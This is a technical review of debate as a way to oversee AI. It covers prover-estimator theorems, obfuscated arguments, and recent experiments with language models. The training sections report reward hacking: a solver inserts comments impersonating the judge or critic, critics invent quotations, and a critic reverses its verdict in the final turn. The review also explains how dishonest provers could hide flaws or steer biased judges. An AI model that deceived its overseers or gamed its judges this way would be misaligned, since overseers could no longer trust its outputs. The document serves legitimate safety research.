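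This is plausible when errors are independent. If nine subclaims are true and each has an independent 10% chance of coming out false, a majority comes out false in fewer than one draw in a thousand. The estimator can instead assign a 10% chance to all nine being false together and a 90% chance to all nine being true. Each subclaim is still off by only 0.1, but the majority vote is now off by 0.1 too, so voting doesn't reduce the error. The first definition doesn't apply to this estimator, because one of its conditional probabilities is completely wrong. Given that the first subclaim is false, the estimator treats the second as certainly false too. The prover can rarely exploit this, since the first subclaim comes out false in only one draw in ten.

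The revised definition uses each subclaim's overall probability and allows any pattern of correlation. Under this definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever errors in the subclaims can overturn the claim, because the estimator can always put all the necessary errors into the same draws.

The original theorem guaranteed an honest prover a reward of at least (1 − ε)/*n* for a question of size *n*, even if the written argument had *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps for some large constant *c*. In the revision, the guaranteed reward depends on ρ and the depth of the tree. The revision also omits the first version's theorem that arguments with enough independent evidence can be made stable.

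### Theorems 6.1 and 6.2

Theorem 6.1 covers questions whose human-checkable argument has at most *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps. It has two parts.

*Completeness.* Suppose that a single prover strategy correctly answers the main question and every subclaim in the tree on all but a fraction γ of the questions. Suppose also that the argument is stable with parameter ρ on all but a fraction γ of the questions. Then there is a prover who averages at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever the estimator does and however much computation it has.

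*Soundness.* For every prover and every η > 0, there is an estimator who holds the prover's average reward to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η.

This estimator is a circuit of size O(*q* 2<sup>3*q*</sup> *n* *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>) that may consult the prover at each gate.

Only completeness requires the prover to have a stable argument and know the answer to every subclaim. Soundness holds even if a dishonest prover builds an unstable argument from subclaims that nobody can answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol may fail to reward the right answer, but it still doesn't reward wrong ones.

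The two guarantees are useful together only if η is small compared with 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, for example η = ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. A prover who is right on 70% of the questions then averages at most (0.7 + ε)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> against the best estimator, while an honest prover averages almost 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

Theorem 6.2 uses this gap to derive a result about the end of training. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the prover, commits to a strategy and the other plays its best response. If γ is at most ε, the prover in any such equilibrium answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε = 1%. This remains true if the prover could still gain slightly less than ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> by changing its strategy.

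To get close to this kind of equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. Guan and Hou have since tested the protocol with language models in *When Debate Fails*.

### Deep trees and the cost of the estimator

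These theorems do not give useful guarantees for the exponentially large trees of 2018. The prime-counting tree for numbers below 2<sup>100</sup> has depth 100, and both counts at each split must be right, so ρ = 2. The guaranteed reward is 1/2<sup>101</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. The bound on the estimator's size contains 1/η<sup>2</sup>, which is at least 2<sup>202</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup>. In general, if the depth grows as a power of *n* and ρ is fixed above 1, the guaranteed reward shrinks exponentially and the bound on the estimator's size grows exponentially.

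A ρ of exactly 1 would avoid this, but then one subclaim at every split would settle the claim above it by itself. The argument would be a single chain of claims, which the debaters could write out. The value of ρ also cannot approach 1 as trees get deeper unless the number of subclaims per claim grows too, because a fixed number of subclaims allows only finitely many rules.

The theorem is therefore useful at most for trees whose depth grows like the logarithm of *n*. These have polynomially many leaves, so written-out debate can in principle handle them too. The question is whether the estimator does less work than a debater who writes out all *q*<sup>*d*</sup> steps. With η = ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, the bound on the estimator's size becomes

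O(*q* 2<sup>3*q*</sup> *n* *d*<sup>2</sup> ρ<sup>2(*d*+1)</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>).

The following arithmetic uses this bound but is not a result from the paper. As the tree gets deeper, the comparison depends mainly on ρ<sup>2*d*</sup> and *q*<sup>*d*</sup>, so the estimator eventually does less work if ρ is below the square root of *q*. A vote of six to three among nine subclaims lies exactly on this boundary because 3<sup>2*d*</sup> = 9<sup>*d*</sup>, and the other factors in the bound make the estimator do more work.

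A unanimous vote of nine has ρ = 1.8, so ρ<sup>2</sup> = 3.24 and the estimator's bound eventually falls below 9<sup>*d*</sup>, the number of leaves in the tree. But with nine subclaims, 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is about 134 million. Even without the factors *n*, *d*<sup>2</sup> and 1/ε<sup>2</sup>, the bound falls below 9<sup>*d*</sup> only at a depth of 22, when the tree has about 10<sup>21</sup> leaves. With 99 subclaims, 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is about 2.5 × 10<sup>89</sup>.

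This factor arises because the proof treats each of the 2<sup>*q*</sup> combinations of answers separately. A trained estimator might need much less computation, since neural networks often find good probabilities without listing every case. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so it doesn't establish that the method reduces computation in practice for any argument people are likely to use.

### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

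In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the estimator's probabilities with a check and a random choice. Their protocol handles the same stable arguments:

1. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false.
2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above the agreed ρ, the prover loses at once.
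3. Otherwise the opponent picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. At the bottom, the judge checks the prover's answer.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ in the revised definition of stability. The opponent gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> of at least 0 and looks for the smallest total weight such that

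Σ<sub>*i* ∈ *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1

for every set *B* of answers whose reversal would change the result. The smallest total is ρ, and the opponent picks each subclaim with probability *t*<sub>*i*</sub>/ρ.

In the vote of six to three, overturning the result requires reversing at least two of the six "true" answers, so a weight of 1/2 on each of the six is enough. The weights total 3, so the opponent picks each answer with probability 1/6. If the main claim is false, at least two of the six are wrong, and the opponent finds a wrong one at least one time in three without needing to know which ones are wrong.

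After *d* rounds, the opponent is on a false branch with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. A tree with nine subclaims per claim and a depth of ten has about 3.5 billion leaves, but each debate has at least a 1 in 59,049 chance of finding an error. About 272,000 debates are enough to expose a false claim with 99% probability. For a depth of log<sub>2</sub> *n*, repeating the debate reduces the work from about *n*<sup>3.17</sup> to *n*<sup>1.58</sup>, which is only a polynomial saving.

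The protocol has no factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, so it can help much more when claims have many subclaims. The previous section described an argument with 10<sup>18</sup> steps as a tree with a million subclaims per claim and a depth of three. If two thirds of the subclaims support each claim in a majority vote, ρ is 4, and a debate exposes a false claim at least one time in 4<sup>3</sup> = 64. Running 293 debates is enough for 99% confidence. The prover writes three million subclaims in each debate, or fewer than a billion in total. For an argument of this shape, the gap between what the model can compute and what it can write out almost disappears, if the prover knows the answer to each subclaim it writes down.

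Li and colleagues also improve the guarantee. Theorem 6.1 holds on average over many questions, and its estimator has to adapt to the particular prover. In the new protocol, the guarantee on the opponent's chance of finding an error holds for every question, and the same honest strategy works against every prover, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides.

The reduction in work requires more from the judge, because each of these debates ends with a question to a person, whereas written-out debate needs at most one question in all.

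Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. They combine the judge and an honest opponent into one checker who can see the whole tree and talk to the prover. The checker can also choose each question to the human-judgment oracle after hearing the previous answers. If every claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves ask the same question, a checker who is right at least 99% of the time needs at least 0.98 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> questions. In the tree where ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is 59,049, this is about 57,900 questions.

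The lower bound leaves two ways forward. One is to use the internal structure of a computation, as classical protocols such as those behind IP = PSPACE do. Here, that would require people to read the code of human judgment, which the researchers find implausible. The other, they suggest, is that the opponent might use its ability to solve the same problems as the prover. Their protocol only requires the opponent to understand how the argument fits together.

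### Correct arguments that one error would overturn

Under Li and colleagues' rules, a prover who correctly says that 50 out of 99 papers support a claim loses if ρ is below 50. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and collapses if one of them is wrong. But some true claims may be supported only by arguments of this kind.

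Barnes raised this problem in June 2025 in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She called the paper's title, which implies that the method avoids obfuscation, "a bit misleading". Irving replied that he agreed, and he and Brown-Cohen write in the post that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

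Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, asked Barnes why the result wasn't a bigger step, given that the protocol guarantees soundness. She answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from her 2020 post.

She saw two kinds of hope. One is that the problem rarely comes up, either because dishonest debaters can't easily build obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought it plausible that her own recipe for obfuscated arguments fails under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. She also wondered whether the honest debaters in her physics experiments should have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she could easily think of exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate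 without examples of translations.

The other hope is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. For example, mathematicians can often see quickly whether a lemma is right, even if a full justification would be very long. Such a protocol could accept some arguments that are both large and unstable.

A reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument. Barnes replied that the first definition ruled out any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof whose steps all have to be correct. The revised definition allows such arguments but doesn't reduce the number of debates they need. If all *q* subclaims have to be true, ρ equals *q*, and the number of debates grows as *q*<sup>*d*</sup>, the number of leaves. She also pointed out that stability trades off against size, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces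 evidence about who is dishonest.

Irving added that the prover must also know the answers to its subclaims. Otherwise, anyone could make an argument stable by encoding it with an algebraic code, like the one in multi-prover proofs, so that a single mistake spreads over many places. The coded argument would contain plenty of independent evidence, but the prover couldn't work out the answers.

One suggestion is to send mathematical proofs to a proof-checking program instead of debating them. This works if someone can write the proof in a formal language. It doesn't help with the earlier claim that none of a program's 1,000 functions contains a certain fault, if a person has to judge each function. One fault makes that claim false, so ρ is 1,000.

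Pfau proposed a dataset for finding out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and they argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence on that question would look like.

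### Evidence that fails together

The first preprint offered one general way to obtain stable arguments. If every question to a person could be replaced by enough independent questions with the same answer, a majority vote would correct occasional mistakes. The idea comes from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and Irving questioned whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell that they are independent.

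An August 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens when errors in the evidence are correlated. Its author doesn't work on debate and notes that nobody who does had checked the argument. Suppose each of nine studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about once in 1,100 cases. If all nine rely on the same dataset and are wrong exactly when the dataset is, a majority is wrong in one case in ten. Adding another 90 studies based on the same data doesn't lower that rate, and a judge who checks single studies finds the same 10% error rate as when the errors are independent.

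Even if the correlation between any two errors is only 0.01, the average is never more reliable than the average of 100 independent pieces of evidence, however many pieces are averaged. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover and refusing to trust a vote when the possible error is too large. It concedes that a patient prover could first build up a clean record.

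The post is about the June 2025 version's theorem on independent evidence, so it isn't an objection to the corrected Theorem 6.1. The revised definition of stability already allows the estimator's errors to occur together. But the same difficulty affects the choice of rule for combining subclaims, because the theorem assumes that a claim is true if most of its subclaims are. Nine studies may each report their data correctly and still all be misleading for the same reason, in which case an honest debate will confirm a false claim.

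Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as believing anything that sounds positive. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it could steer the debate towards claims that people misjudge. Irving replied that debate only speeds up what a judge could do by following every branch, so it can produce the same errors, although he hoped some protocols could resist certain kinds of error.

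## 2024 to 2026: what experiments with language models show about long arguments

Neither the theorems on prover-estimator debate nor experiments with language models have shown whether trained models can find a flaw in an argument too large to write out. The experiments leave this open because their debates are short. One model gives an answer, another usually objects once or twice, and the judge reads the whole exchange. Most of the failures in these experiments happened because a debater fooled the judge, not because nobody could find the flaw.

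### Texts that the judge couldn't see

Early experiments often made the judge weaker by hiding information from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) did this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Only the debaters could read the passage, so a short quotation from it might settle the question.

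Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate could beat consultancy when the passage was hidden from the judge, but had less of an advantage when the judge could read it too. A second 2024 paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, led by Zachary Kenton, also covered mathematics, code and logic with nothing hidden, and found smaller gains there.

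Researchers next trained models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from this training, again on questions from QuALITY. In all the QuALITY experiments, a debater can learn the truth by reading the passage, so none of them tests debate on an argument tree with more branches than anyone can search.

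### When the judge sees the whole answer

Elasky and colleagues hid no information from the judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems.

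The table gives the judges' macro-F1, which is the average of their scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who accepts every solution scores badly.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
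| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

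Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains over consultancy. One of these gains, gpt-oss on mathematics, looks less impressive because the judge scored 0.750 when given only the solution. Consultancy lowered that score, and debate only restored it.

The speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference. A single objection, such as an input on which a program fails, was enough here. Recursive debate depends on its later rounds, and we can't learn from this result whether they help when the argument is much larger.

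Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Even the successful judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This may be partly because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. A commenter pointed out that a critic and a judge from the same family may miss the same errors.

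Debate can help one judge and hurt another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The evidence for the fall is weaker, since a difference of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

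A model trained on a judge's verdicts has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They compared a version in which the judge saw only the solution with one in which a critic, trained alongside the model, first argued that the solution was wrong.

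Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

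The critic could also fool the judge. Without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the same work, that accuracy then collapsed. The team limited critiques to 150 words, which stabilised training but may also have kept out good explanations of subtle flaws.

In a written-out debate, 150 words would be plenty for a critic to name the bad step and win. Kenton and colleagues instead asked their judge whether the final answer was right. A bad step doesn't settle that question, because faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer. So the judge may have to solve the problem itself, even after the critic has found a real mistake.

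One of their side experiments separates finding a flaw from convincing the judge. They trained critics on fixed solutions whose correctness they knew. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was correct learned to do so accurately, while one that had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. The critic could evidently recognise wrong answers but had difficulty convincing the judge that they were wrong. An obfuscated argument causes trouble even with a perfect judge, because the honest debater has no flaw to point to.

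Extra rounds helped only when the judge was very weak. With the normal judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the solver reply to the critic. When they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply then made the verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge.

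They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on MATH, an easier collection of competition problems. Two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated before a Llama 3.1 judge with 8 billion parameters. Each training step used 512 debates, and each turn had at most 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The solver became more accurate and outperformed one trained without a critic, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In debates with four turns, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then call it wrong in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single run of each format, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

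### The price of going deeper

Researchers can imitate some effects of training by generating many answers and keeping the ones that win. The research group Arcadia Alignment did this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge. The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean.

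When the researchers chose the programs that the judge liked best, accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference to accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs.

These debates had at most three turns. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. Adding a fourth turn, with 20 responses to each reply, would take another million calls per question and cost nearly $10,000 more at the same price per call. The method becomes too expensive long before debates reach the depth at which obfuscated arguments matter.

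The critics also couldn't reason privately before speaking, so they often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge was less likely to accept their claims. More computation before speaking might solve this for a short program, but not if the critic had to search a million places.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou built the first trained version of prover-estimator debate and presented it at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Two separately trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct served as the prover and the estimator on questions from QuALITY, and the estimator could read the passage. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge and assessed the last claim by majority vote.

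Training ran for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. The models couldn't yet produce a coherent argument tree, let alone hide a flaw in one. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they used shallow trees, built no test with hidden flaws and had no measure of obfuscation. So we can't tell whether obfuscated arguments appeared or whether the protocol would have caught them.

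The paper describes the failure as a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not merely a matter of scale. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it used small models and limited hardware, which the paper lists among its limitations. The 8-billion-parameter model needed four days for 120 rounds.

The training also differed from the protocol in the theorem, because the estimator learned from labels marking each subclaim as true or false. Those labels are available for questions about a passage, but developers who had them for every subclaim in a huge tree wouldn't need the debate.

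### One wrong line in a longer proof

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring how length affects the search for a flaw, although their test has no debate. They took mathematical proofs of different lengths, changed one line in each, for example by reversing an inequality, and asked a model whether the proof was correct and, if not, which line was wrong. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer.

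The models were reasoning models of early 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and newer ones could probably handle longer proofs. Half of the proofs in the collection have at most about 16 lines, and three quarters have at most about 32, which is short by the standards of this debate. The inserted flaw doesn't explain the whole drop, since the models also made mistakes on unaltered proofs, partly because the collection itself contains errors.

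As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have had language models debate deliberately constructed obfuscated arguments. The closest evidence is still the informal work with people in 2020.

### How to measure the effect of length

Such an experiment could use programs with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 functions of similar difficulty. Half the programs would contain one faulty function and the other half none. A debater would claim that every function is safe, and its opponent would have to name the faulty one. The researchers would run the test as follows:

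1. Give the opponent the same amount of computation for every program length, and then repeat the test with computation that grows with the length.
2. Record whether the opponent says that there is a fault and whether it names the right function.
3. Show the judge the real fault in a separate trial, to find out whether it recognises the fault when someone points to it.

If the opponent names the right function and the judge rejects the objection, the judge has made the error. If the judge recognises the fault in the separate trial but the opponent never finds it, the argument was too hard for the opponent to search.

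*FaithSieve* (2026) scores systems separately on telling valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones and on finding the first wrong step. The second score matters more here, because both debaters know that an obfuscated argument has a false conclusion.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested how well eight models found errors in written reasoning. When the final answer was wrong, giving the models the correct answer raised the average share of errors they detected by about 30 percentage points. That higher score can be misleading, because the models could tell that something was wrong by comparing the two answers, without finding the bad step. When faulty reasoning led to a correct answer, the same information made them more likely to miss the error.

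The results would show whether the opposing model can tell where a fault is likely to be. Suppose it can check only 1,000 functions. If it chose them at random without repeating any, it would always find the fault among 1,000 functions, but only 10% of the time among 10,000 and 1% among 100,000. If its success rate falls more slowly than this, it is choosing better than at random. If it always finds the fault, length alone isn't an obstacle at these sizes.

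Inserted faults may again be easier to spot than natural ones. To test a flaw that neither debater can find, researchers could use the earlier factoring example, in which one debater claims that none of many intervals contains a prime factor. The researchers would choose the primes, so they would know which intervals contain a factor. If all the intervals are equally likely to contain one, the opponent should do no better than chance. If it did better, that would mean the test contained clues to the answer.

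Recursive debates need one more measurement, which is how often the opponent picks a branch that contains the flaw. If there is only one flaw and the opponent has the same chance of choosing correctly at every fork, small differences in that chance grow quickly with depth:

| Chance of the right branch at each fork | Still on the right path after 3 forks | After 20 forks | After 100 forks |
|---|---|---|---|
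| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 73% | 12% | 0.003% |

An opponent who is right 90% of the time at each fork would look fairly capable in a debate with three forks, but would almost never find the flaw in a tree as deep as the one for counting primes below 2<sup>100</sup>.
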